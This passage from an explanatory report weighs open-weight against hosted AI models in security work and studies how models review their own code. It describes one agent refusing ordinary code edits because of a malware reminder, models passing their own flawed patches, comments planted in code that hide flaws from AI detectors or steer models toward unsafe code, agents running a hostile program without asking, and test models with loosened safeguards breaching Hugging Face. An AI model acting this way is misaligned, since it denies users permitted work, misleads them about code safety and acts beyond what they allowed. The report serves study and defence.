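| Qwen3.6 | Laptop | 49 | 34 |
| GLM-5 | Cloud | 49 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cloud | 43 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 | Laptop | 17 | Not tested |

Nohl warns that an equal number of findings doesn't mean equal ability. The table counts what the models reported, including any false alarms. Professional testers and a team of developers checked the quality of the findings, but Nohl doesn't publish how many were real. A model can also get a higher count by reporting findings that a more selective model would leave out. Qwen rated 20 of its 49 findings on the dashboard as high or critical, compared with 11 of 43 for Opus, and Nohl describes Qwen's ratings as aggressive.

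Qwen also had help from a Claude model, which planned the review and broke it into six small tasks for Qwen. Claude worked from the list of files and other information about the program, without seeing the source code, and could also merge the results into a report. Dividing the work this way helped the large models too. On the dashboard, Opus's count rose from 22 to 43 and GLM-5's from 28 to 54. The results in the table therefore reflect the harness as much as the models.

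Nohl's best evidence for the critics is that the models found different flaws. Only two of the 53 categories of flaw appeared in all four models' results, though this is partly because Gemma was absent from the second program. Gemma was the weakest of the four, but it found disabled permission checks in five parts of the dashboard, which Opus missed. This is similar to the flaw on the invoice page. An attacker needs only one such flaw, and a free model on a laptop may be enough to find it.

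Attacking a network or a browser is harder, and government testers have measured a clear gap between open-weight models and the frontier on these tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that in July 2026, GLM 5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a long attack against a simulated company network, GLM 5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap for the newer GLM 5.3, using Epoch AI's index.

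Models are improving so fast that a lag of a few months can mean a big difference in ability. In July, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measured how far it got towards a working exploit. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, on any of the flaws. The leading models achieved it on 20, on average. Kimi K3 also completed the simulated company attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven.

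So when Bianco wrote in August that open-weight models had closed most of the gap in reasoning, they were still far behind at writing exploits. But in December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the newest Kimi performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new networks with better security. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only that June and restricts who can use it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one of the networks, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two. Kimi refused none of the tasks.

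By then the best closed models had also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network in every completed run, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 never did. None of these simulated networks has people defending it, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-run bank. AISI also switched off the two OpenAI models' safeguards before testing them. Their lead over the other two models therefore shows what an attacker would gain if the best models had no safeguards.

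For many attacks, though, a model that is six months behind is good enough. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM 5.3 produced a working attack on each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The model relied partly on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and no provider's safeguards intervened.

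The low price is a little misleading, because the researchers had already spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments. They spent about the same on Chrome and didn't break in. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a separate flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla and Mozilla has fixed. A criminal with no budget probably couldn't have done this in October, but a well-funded group could have, and no AI company would have seen it happening if the group used a downloaded model.

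### Do defenders depend on hosted models?

Bianco's claim that most teams have to rely on a few AI companies is too strong for code review. Hugging Face, Ng's team and the Estonian developer all switched to an open-weight model and finished their work. Nohl ran Qwen on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, and it finished each program in under 90 minutes. A team without suitable hardware can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, but it then has to send its code and logs to that company.

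The critics' two claims also weaken each other. If the unrestricted models are nearly as good, a defender who is refused loses only the time it takes to switch. If they are much worse, the defender loses more, but so does every attacker the safeguards keep from using the better model.

Their argument is strongest during an attack, when the time it takes to switch models can be decisive. The attacker has had weeks to choose a model and set it up, while the defender may have to do both with the intruder already inside. Bianco thinks defenders normally have an advantage because they only have to notice the attacker once, at any step. A refusal that halts the investigation reduces that advantage. He also worries that intruders might trigger refusals on purpose.

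A refusal during a planned review is mostly a nuisance for the web shop, because the owner can install another model the next day and the invoice flaw will still be there to find. But if the model refuses while someone is copying the invoices, the delay could give that person time to steal the customers' data.

### What safeguards do achieve

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. For a few months, only closed models can find certain flaws or carry out certain attacks, and defenders can use those models to repair their software before everyone has the same abilities. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

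This is probably the best argument for safeguards, but it depends on defenders being able to use the closed models during those months. If the safeguards block most defenders as well as attackers, defenders won't get much preparation done in that time. So anyone who accepts AISI's reasoning has as much reason as Bianco to object when a model refuses to review its user's own code.

A company that hosts a model can also log and monitor how people use it, adjust its classifiers, ban accounts and withdraw the model. It permanently gives up all of these controls when it releases a model's weights.

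Attackers have used hosted models despite this. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), in autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself, and the attackers had used Claude. The case is evidence against safeguards as a barrier, because the attackers got past them, but it supports monitoring, because Anthropic noticed the campaign and could warn others. No AI company could have noticed it this way if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers. The case also suggests that even capable attackers found a hosted model worth the risk of exposure, though open-weight models were further behind at that time.

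Booz Allen adds that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Its summary doesn't name the models they used, so the case could support either side.

Safeguards may matter more against people with little skill. Nohl found that Gemma gave incomplete results and lost track of its instructions when given the whole review as a single task. Someone who can't divide up an attack would get less from a small model than an expert would, so a strong model's refusal would hold them back more. But this protection is shrinking. Martin reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's networks cost about $42, and the newer open-weight models need less and less guidance.

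The number of attacks that refusals have prevented is very hard to estimate. An AI company can count the requests it blocks and the accounts it bans, but it can't tell whether the person behind a banned account gave up, opened another account or downloaded GLM. If Bianco's unsourced claim about state-sponsored groups is right, bans mostly move those groups elsewhere. That may well be true of governments, which have the money and staff to run their own models, but it may not be true of a teenager who wanted to break into the web shop.

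### Why both sides cite the July intrusion

OpenAI says the models that broke into Hugging Face were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model, and that it had reduced their refusals for the test.

Supporters of safeguards can therefore present the intrusion as an example of what happens without them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) makes this connection, observing that models are increasingly able to carry out complex operations, particularly with their safeguards off. Critics point out that models with working safeguards refused to help the victim. In the same article, Delangue of Hugging Face calls for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

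The case gives limited support to either side. OpenAI didn't run the same test with the usual safeguards on, so nobody knows whether those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. The attacker was an AI company's own experiment, using permissions that no outsider had, rather than a criminal who had chosen an unrestricted open-weight model. Ng cites the case against the idea that closed models are safe and open ones dangerous, but the closed models involved were not the versions available to the public.

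The intrusion is better evidence that testing AI models can itself cause harm, because companies have to switch safeguards off to find out what their models can do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic later found signs that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. Stricter refusals for customers would not have prevented harm from such tests.

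### What would help defenders, and what it would cost

Like Lee at SANS, Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. Running it needn't be expensive. On tasks that both models always solved in AISI's tests, GLM 5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 $15.17.

The testing takes more effort. Cisco Talos tried 66 combinations of Anthropic and OpenAI models and reasoning settings on a single log-analysis task and found no clear winner. More reasoning often cost more without improving the result, and sometimes made it worse. Talos recommends running each candidate several times on a team's own cases, with the prompts and tools its analysts use. A small team would have to find time for this and repeat it whenever a much better model came out.

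Using a model that refuses nothing also removes one of the checks on the team's own agents. Bianco wants organisations to build their own limits into the harness, where an authorised person can lift one temporarily during an investigation. This gives a security team control it lacks with a hosted model, but also makes it responsible for getting those limits right. If they fail, there is no second safeguard at an AI company that might stop an agent from damaging a live system.

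Nohl's division of labour is cheaper because a hosted model plans the review and a local one reads the code. Fable 5 never refused to do the planning and did it about as well as Opus 4.8. The hosted model doesn't receive the source code, but it does receive file names and the program's structure, which some customers would also want to keep private. This approach works for a planned review, but incident response requires reading the attack itself.

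Bianco also recommends tracking how often models refuse. A team that knows its refusal rate for a task such as malware analysis can decide whether it needs a fallback. But an automatic count will miss polite refusals, and the rate changes with what the team asks each month. A fixed set of test requests would solve this, but sending the same suspicious-looking requests every week might trigger the extra checks that OpenAI applies to some accounts.

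Organisations in the same industry could share a model. Ten regional banks, for example, could split the cost of the hardware and of the people who test and maintain the model. They would also put their logs and perhaps their source code through one system, which would make it an attractive target. They would need a small vetting scheme of their own to decide which employees at which banks may use the model and for what.

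Of these remedies, only faster vetting by the AI companies would give more defenders the best closed models with fewer blocks. That would help a lot as long as those models are well ahead of the ones anyone can download, and it would let more people use the preparation time that AISI describes. But a reviewer who has an hour to check an applicant will miss more false identities than one who has a week. An attacker approved by mistake gets a stronger model than any they could download, with its safeguards loosened.

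## Does a model judge its own code fairly?

A model that never refuses can still be a poor reviewer if it wrote the code. Trębacz (2025) reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI reviews every internal pull request with a tool that is part of the same Codex model that writes code. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes engineers who have Codex review its own changes before it asks for further reviews. Similarly, the web shop's owner has a model write the invoice page and then asks it, in the same chat, whether the page is safe.

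A model's review of its own code could be too lenient for three reasons. The model may favour its own work and accept faults it would flag in another model's code, which researchers call self-preference. It may have a blind spot for the faults it missed while writing the code, and would probably miss them in anyone's code. Or it may show self-attribution bias, rating the code more highly because the conversation presents it as the model's own earlier answer.

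Each problem needs a different remedy. Starting a new conversation changes how the page is presented but doesn't remove the model's blind spots. Using a different model helps with those only if its blind spots are different from the first model's.

### The same patch in an old and a new conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a patch was presented changed how ten models from 2024 and 2025 rated it. In the baseline, the user pasted a patch into a new conversation and asked for a rating. In a second version, the patch appeared as the model's previous message before the user asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single answer.

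In one experiment, the models wrote patches for real problems in open-source projects and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests then showed which patches worked. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that there would be plenty of plausible but wrong patches.

When the model rated patches in a new conversation, its ratings had an AUC of 0.99, meaning that in about 99 of 100 random pairs of a working and a failing patch, the working one got the higher rating. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the patch was the model's previous message and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one answer. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so the bias was strongest on the patches that a review most needs to catch. These figures seem to come from GPT-5's patches rather than an average across models, though all the models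 showed the bias in at least some settings.

In another experiment, the researchers added code comments that looked like maintainers' notes and steered the model towards unsafe code, such as code open to SQL injection. They kept the cases where the model had followed the comment, then asked it to rate the patch's risk or decide whether to approve it. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own. The planted comment may have contributed to the approvals if it was still in the conversation.

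Letting a model reason more before it answered had no consistent effect. But the tasks were short and simple, and Khullar and colleagues didn't test the long sessions in which coding agents now do much of their work.

### Telling the model who wrote the code

Telling a model that it wrote the code was usually not enough to produce much bias. When the researchers pasted an unsafe patch into a new conversation and said that the model had written it, the average rating was typically within half a point, on a ten-point scale, of the rating for the same patch attributed to another author or to no one.

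The bias also often disappeared when the researchers presented another model's patch as the reviewing model's own previous message. Claude Sonnet 4 still had an AUC of 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches this way. So the bias is strongest when the model wrote the code and the code also appears as its earlier answer. A company that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of other people's patches could therefore measure an AUC of 0.99 but get about 0.9 in practice.

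It isn't clear how a model would recognise its own code, and the evidence suggests that models don't do so reliably. According to *Style, Not Self* (2026), models rely on surface cues of style when they guess who wrote a piece of code. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim code as their own if it had solved the problem, and that leftover formatting could change a model's guess.

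Labels can bias a model's judgement in other tasks. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored sets of constraints for stories. They didn't favour their own sets when the sets were unlabelled. But a set's score rose when the researchers labelled it as the model's own and fell when they labelled it as another's, whoever had really made it. A label may influence judgements of taste more than judgements of whether a patch works. Either way, hiding the author from the reviewer takes little effort. Pull requests often name the model that wrote them, and a harness can remove that line before the review.

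### Does a new session find more flaws?

Asking for a review in the same chat is simple and can cost less because the model has already processed the text. Starting the review in a new chat is also easy. Anthropic's harness gives its checking agent a fresh environment, and *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a company's tool that runs inside a developer's coding agent but starts each reviewer without the earlier conversation.

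The evidence that reviewing in a new session helps is weaker when the reviewer has to list errors rather than give a rating. For *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten pieces of Python code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them, either in the original session or in a new one. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are.

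Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For code alone, the scores were 40.7% and 37.0%, respectively. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, clearly worse than a review in a new session. It raised more false alarms and found fewer of the planted errors.

The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for new sessions. Song later excluded one of the three same-session runs after discovering that 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. With that run included, the advantage would have been statistically significant. The remaining same-model records also have no raw output to check them against, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against an advantage.

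Song's experiment also provides little evidence about whether models miss mistakes they made while writing, because Song planted the errors after the model had written the text. A model may also have less room to be lenient when listing errors than when giving a score, which could explain why Song found a smaller effect than Khullar and colleagues.

Song cites a study by Tsui that supports doing the review in a fresh session. Models in that study often failed to correct an error in their own output, even though they corrected the same error when it came from outside. The average rate of such failures was 64.5% across 14 open-source models, none of which was trained to reason at length before answering.

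For the shop's owner, opening a new chat is worth the small effort, especially for a yes-or-no question such as whether to publish the page. Asking "are you sure?" in the old chat seems worse than asking once.

### Favouritism, or the same misunderstanding twice?

Many early measurements of self-preference did not separate bias from accurate judgment. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may simply be right. When the answers are code, researchers can run tests to find out.

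Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this with 12 models, which wrote solutions to 177 programming problems. The models then judged whether their own and each other's solutions would pass particular tests, 5,685 in all. For each judge, the researchers calculated

ratio = share of its own failures that it passed / share of unrelated models' failures that it passed.

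A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. It was close to 1 for a few models, such as Gemma 3 12B.

GPT-5's ratio overstates how much it favors its own code. Its verdicts were right 97% of the time, so it rarely passed other models' failures, which means even a modest number of mistakes about its own code produces a high ratio. A model that codes well also fails mostly on hard tests, where a judge is more likely to make mistakes. When Pombal and colleagues compared only solutions that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between about 7 and 15, which is still very high.

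The remaining effect may come from misunderstanding rather than favouritism. A model that misinterprets a problem when writing code will probably misinterpret it again when judging, and so pass its failing solution even without recognising the code as its own. This would raise the ratio just as favouritism would. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference correlates with a model's ability to recognise its own output, which points towards favouritism but doesn't prove it. The difference matters in practice because hiding the author's name doesn't correct a misunderstanding.

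On a separate instruction-following test, a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Self-preference also appears where there are no tests to run. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models each ranked medical answers, and on average a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

### Accepting a correction

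A different study found no self-preference. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. It used 85 drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write everything in capitals. A program confirmed that each draft was wrong and that a proposed edit would fix it. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, while a model from another family made the same choice in a new conversation.

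Models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own text, and other models rejected 20.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the models that wrote the text to 2.7 points more, so there is no sign that the models defended their own text.

This is reassuring, but the comparison is rough. The outside models' rejection rate ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they were judging, so the result depends heavily on which models are used for comparison. The four models were also mid-tier, and the edits were to text rather than code. For code, the finding suggests that a model would accept a repair that adds the shop's missing ownership check if someone showed it one. It doesn't show whether the model would have noticed the missing check itself.

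Guey and Bougault also examined the reasons for the 39 rejections by authors. In 38 cases, the stated reason was that the edit was inadequate or broke something, and in the other it was a preference for the original. But a model biased toward its own wording might well cite a flaw in the edit too.

### Comments on 248,641 pull requests

If AI products went easy on their own code, they might leave fewer comments when reviewing it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 public pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 that one AI product wrote and at least one reviewed. In 208,145 of them, or 84%, the same product did both. Most of these came from GitHub's Copilot. Codex reviewed roughly half of its own pull requests, while Claude Code reviewed only 10 of its own.

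Four products had reviewed enough code of both kinds for a comparison. The table shows the average number of comments per pull request.

| Reviewer | Other products' code | Its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |

Three of the four commented more on their own code, by 58% to 65%, and Codex showed practically no difference. Leniency would have produced fewer comments, but the result is poor evidence of strictness. A few pull requests with very many comments account for most of the gap, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't match the two groups by size, programming language or project. The extra comments might just reflect larger changes or worse code.

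One product may run several models, and two products may share one, so some "same-product" reviews involve different models. Nobody knows how many bugs the pull requests contained, so the data can't show how many the reviewers missed.

The study is more useful as a measure of how common the practice is. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) suggests that there is often no recorded human review to catch what the AI overlooks. In repositories that receive pull requests from both people and agents, it found that 57.6% of the agents' reviewed pull requests had reviews only from other agents or bots, and 8.1% only from people.

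### Seventy of 89 proven flaws

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested whether models can see the flaws in their own code at all by giving them back code that was provably unsafe. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI and analysed the code with their own tool, COBALT.

Blain and Noiseux first asked models to write programs for security-sensitive tasks. In a typical flaw, the program multiplied the number of items by the size of each to work out how much memory to reserve. A very large number of items could make the result wrap round to a small one, and the program would then write past the end of the reserved memory. They used a mathematical solver called Z3 to search for an input that would cause such a fault, and counted the flaw as proven if it found one.

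Researchers took 89 programs with proven flaws, written by five models, and asked each model to review the security of its own programs. The models recognised 70 of the programs (78.7%) as vulnerable. Results ranged from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to all 17 for Mistral Large.

The models could recognise most of these flaws when asked, so they evidently had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it while writing. Telling them in advance to write secure code reduced the share of programs with a flaw only from 64.8% to 60.8%. *SPLASH* (2026) likewise argues that a capable model's security knowledge stays inactive while it writes, and that a separate audit of the finished program activates it. If so, even a model's review of its own code is much better than no review.

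But the 78.7% may overstate how well the models review code. Blain and Noiseux included no secure programs in the review, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Some models may have scored well partly by flagging too much, since the models in AWS's tests flagged a lot of safe code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also warns that more elaborate instructions can make models criticise correct code more. Mistral Large's perfect score could therefore reflect either skill at finding vulnerabilities or a tendency to flag code whether or not it is safe.

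The experiment also lacks a comparison with other reviewers. Having GPT-4o review Mistral's programs and Mistral review GPT-4o's might have shown whether a model reviews its own code less well than another model does. The models are also old now, and the request told them to look for security problems, which is a strong hint. *SecReason* (2026) describes a model that reviewed its own draft without outside help and missed the omission that made the draft unsafe. In one of that paper's evaluations, 13.2% to 35.6% of the models' working programs failed a security test, depending on the model.

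### Greptile's exchange of reviewers

Greptile, a company that sells AI code review, made the missing comparison, though for bugs in general rather than only security flaws. *Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (Caridad, 2026) describes a test on 500 pull requests by Claude Code and 500 by Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed all of them three times, and another model decided which of their comments matched a list of verified bugs. The table shows the share of serious bugs each reviewer found.

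| Reviewer | Claude Code's pull requests | Codex's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.0% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 50.5% |

On each set of pull requests, the model that hadn't written the code did slightly better at finding bugs than the one that had. Caridad concludes more broadly that both models find more bugs in the other's code than in their own, but this is true only of GPT-5.5, which found 62.0% of the bugs in Claude's code and 50.5% in Codex's. Opus also found a larger share in Claude's code than in Codex's.

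One can defend Greptile's conclusion by supposing that Codex's bugs were harder to find. Both reviewers did worse on them, but Opus's recall was only 6.3 points lower on Codex's code than on Claude's, while GPT-5.5's was 11.5 points lower. GPT-5.5's additional 5.2-point drop could reflect a disadvantage in reviewing one's own code or the two models' different strengths, and two models are too few to distinguish these explanations.

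The gaps between the reviewers are also small, at 2.0 and 3.2 points, and Caridad gives no confidence intervals. Together, the two sets contained roughly 1,500 verified comments. Even if the sets were equally large and every comment concerned a serious bug, the gaps would be about 15 and 24 bugs out of 750. Running each review three times evens out variation between a model's runs, but a different selection of pull requests could still have changed the result.

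GPT-5.5 also received extra help, in the form of an instruction to aim for about 7 to 10 comments per review. Without it, the model posted only one or two, compared with seven or eight from Opus, and its recall was very low. Caridad found that it often noticed a bug but left it out of the review, and blamed OpenAI's built-in instructions, which limit it to reporting a narrow range of problems. The added instruction solved this. Adding it was reasonable, but GPT-5.5's two-point lead on Claude's code now depends on the instruction's wording. Caridad doesn't report how many of the extra comments were false alarms.

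For six of the eight types of bug, the model whose code had more of that type was worse at finding it. Security flaws, for example, made up 9.4% of the bugs in Claude's code and 6.7% in Codex's, and GPT-5.5 was better than Opus at finding them (72.4% against 68.4%). This pattern may partly result from how the figures were calculated. If they combine both sets of code, a reviewer that does better on Claude's code will also tend to look better at finding the bugs that are common there.

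Greptile has a commercial interest in the result, because the same post announces a feature that sends each pull request to a different model from the one that wrote it. The company calls the feature experimental. Caridad thinks the difference would have been larger a year earlier.

### How much does a different model add?

Two reviewers help most if they miss different flaws. If each misses 40% of the flaws and their misses are unrelated, 16% get past both. If they always miss the same flaws, 40% still get past, the same as with one reviewer.

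*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) extended the earlier experiment to reviewers from other companies. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, which wrote the material, found 64 of the 150 planted errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of 145 errors compared with 82. The gain may therefore come largely from GPT-5.4 being better at reviewing this material, rather than from using a different model.

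Opus, which wrote the code, also reviewed it best, with an F1 of 40.7% in a new session compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 led by 42.1% to 24.5%. The code result is the opposite of what Greptile's conclusion would predict, but Song used only ten pieces of code and didn't test whether the difference was significant. The material was in Korean and the scoring program relied partly on Korean keywords, so it may have scored the Opus reviews too low, since many of them were in English.

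The errors that the two models found also overlapped more than they would by chance. In the mixed pair, Opus found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their successes had been unrelated, both would have found about 24 of the same errors (56 × 64 / 150), but they had 35 in common. Both models missed 65. At least part of the overlap is because some errors are harder for any reviewer to find.

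Larger studies have had similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had models judge factual claims and reported that choosing models from different families made their errors less correlated but didn't remove their shared blind spot.

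A different model is still worth trying as a reviewer for important code, and Cloudflare already uses one to judge its findings. But the reviewer should be about as capable as the model that wrote the code. In Song's experiment, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% overall, while the model that wrote the code scored 28.6% when it reviewed in a new session. Using a second provider also means sending the code to another company, whose safeguards may block the review.

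Switching to a different reviewer doesn't add information that neither model has. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without a separate statement of what the code is supposed to do, a reviewer can only check the code against itself. A threat model like the web shop's gives any reviewer, including the model that wrote the page, rules to check the code against. The test with two customer accounts is better because its result doesn't depend on any model's judgment of the code.

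## What happens when a model reviews its own software, or code that addresses it?

Even if a model didn't write the program it reviews, it may run inside that program, as when Ng's team had OpenWorker review OpenWorker, or its maker may sell the program. The code may also contain text meant for the reviewer. There is little evidence on how models treat their own or their makers' software, but researchers have run several tests of how text in code can mislead a reviewer.

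### Refusals that could look like loyalty

Suppose a model, asked to take apart the program it runs in, declined to copy out the program's standing instructions because they were proprietary. The model might decline to copy out any firm's confidential text, so this wouldn't necessarily be self-protection. The refusal also wouldn't show whether the model would report a flaw in the program.

Refusals can also come from text that the surrounding software adds. In a post titled *Regression*, a user of Anthropic's managed agents complains that the software attached a reminder to every file the agent read, telling it to check for malware. The agent would check, conclude that the file was harmless, and then take the reminder as a ban on changing any code. The user was working on an employer's ordinary code. If something similar happened in a review of Claude Code, an observer could easily mistake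 the refusal for loyalty to Anthropic.

### Claude models search Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published more than 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. Phoenix Security, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, started searching it that evening. Its *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* describes how static analysis produced over 100 findings. A tool built on Claude Opus 4.5 helped reduce them to eight, and OpenAI's Codex helped build proofs of concept. Claude Opus 4.6 then checked whether the assumptions about the code were correct. Three flaws remained, and in each, Claude Code turned text that an outsider might control, such as a setting or a file name, into a command.

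Anthropic's models therefore helped to find flaws in Anthropic's product. Phoenix mentions that the models showed some reluctance to develop exploits, which had to be overcome, but models show that reluctance with anyone's software. The case is still weak evidence that the models are even-handed. More than 90 of the first findings were later dropped, and Phoenix doesn't report whether any of them were real, so a model that went slightly easy on Claude Code during triage could have produced the same result.

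Anthropic was less receptive than its models and closed two of the three reports as "Informative". Exploiting the flaw in one report required control of an environment variable (a setting that programs inherit from the system around them), which Anthropic said "implies existing code execution". Anthropic said the behaviour in the other report was intended and compared it to a similar feature of Git. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code Critical vulnerability* replies that an attacker can often change such a setting by editing a text file, without running anything, and that Git's feature has led to seven CVEs since 2020.

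All three flaws have CVE numbers. OSV's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026), a public database entry for the flaw that Phoenix considers the most dangerous, rates it critical. NVD's *CVE-2026-35022*, the US government's entry, gets its references and weakness classification from VulnCheck. The entries make the flaw easy to track, but they don't show whether Anthropic was right to call the behaviour intended.

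The flyingpenguin security blog post *Anthropic Black Eye Grows as External Commodity AI Exposes Vulns* draws the harsher conclusion that either Mythos missed these flaws in its own maker's product or it found them and Anthropic shipped them anyway. Anthropic may also not have run Mythos on this part of the program, or a model may have reported the behaviour and a person decided that it was acceptable. The company's reply to Phoenix fits that last explanation, which would mean that the leniency came from a person rather than a model.

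Willison's notes on a conversation about how Anthropic uses its own tools say that people still review critical changes to Claude Code by hand, but the team increasingly leaves the "outer layers" to automated review. A Claude-based assistant now lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. Claude models may therefore write the code, review it and later run inside it, so self-attribution bias could affect their reviews in addition to any leniency towards the product.

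There appears to be no published controlled test of whether a model treats its maker's code differently. Such a test could plant the same flaw in code labelled as Anthropic's and in code labelled as a competitor's, then compare how often Claude reports it. Without one, users can only guess from their own experience. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports complaints that Claude works against people doing machine learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades such answers when the model is in use, but said that it had limited some AI research skills in Fable 5.2 during training. These complaints aren't about code review, but they show why anecdotes can't settle the question, since a skill the maker has limited looks to users much like one the model never learned.

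### Why text in the code can mislead a reviewer

Prompt injection works because a model receives both its owner's instructions and the code it reviews as text. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* that a model update can't fix this, because the problem lies in how these systems handle language.

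Comments often help a model work out what the programmer intended, so ignoring all of them would make a review worse. But the person who wrote the code also wrote the comments, and may be wrong or lying.

Misleading text can lead a model to call a flawed program safe. If the model can also run commands, the text can get it to carry out an attack during the review.

### Comments that change the verdict

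Checkmarx's *Bypassing Claude Code* describes tests of Claude Code's security review command when it was new. The command found several simple flaws and one similar to the invoice flaw: a website deleted a comment before checking who owned it. But it reported no vulnerabilities in plainly dangerous code that had a code comment presenting it as a harmless demonstration. There were other false clues too, since the files sat in a test directory and listed outside packages whose names suggested a simulation. Checkmarx sells code-scanning tools that compete with such reviews, and it describes individual cases without giving a failure rate.

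Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) ran a larger experiment in *ALIBI* to isolate the effect of comments. They had a model write 125 pieces of code, each with a null-pointer flaw, where a program uses a memory address without checking that there is one. They gave the code to four AI vulnerability detectors and kept the cases each detector flagged correctly. Then they added comments falsely claiming that the code was safe, and changed nothing else.

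A short, fixed comment hid 39 of 438 flaws (9%), while comments tailored to the detector's own explanation of the flaw hid 426 of 444 (96%). The second rate was so high because the attacker could try ten styles of comment for each flaw and revise them up to five times, and one success was enough. An outsider who submits a change once and never sees the reviewer's reasoning would do much worse.

The detectors were also fairly weak. Two were small specialised models, and the other two used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are long out of date. Current models may be harder to fool, though the experiment can't show by how much.

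Most of the successful comments claimed that evidence outside the visible code, such as another part of the program or an earlier test, had ruled the flaw out. The detectors had already found the flaw, but dropped their correct conclusion because of claims they couldn't check.

### Text that makes the reviewer run something

In July 2026 Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, showed the more serious kind of damage. They added a hostile program to a copy of geopy, a library for looking up map coordinates, along with documentation that made running the program look like a normal part of security testing. When they asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security, both agents ran the hostile program on the computer that hosted them, without asking the user.

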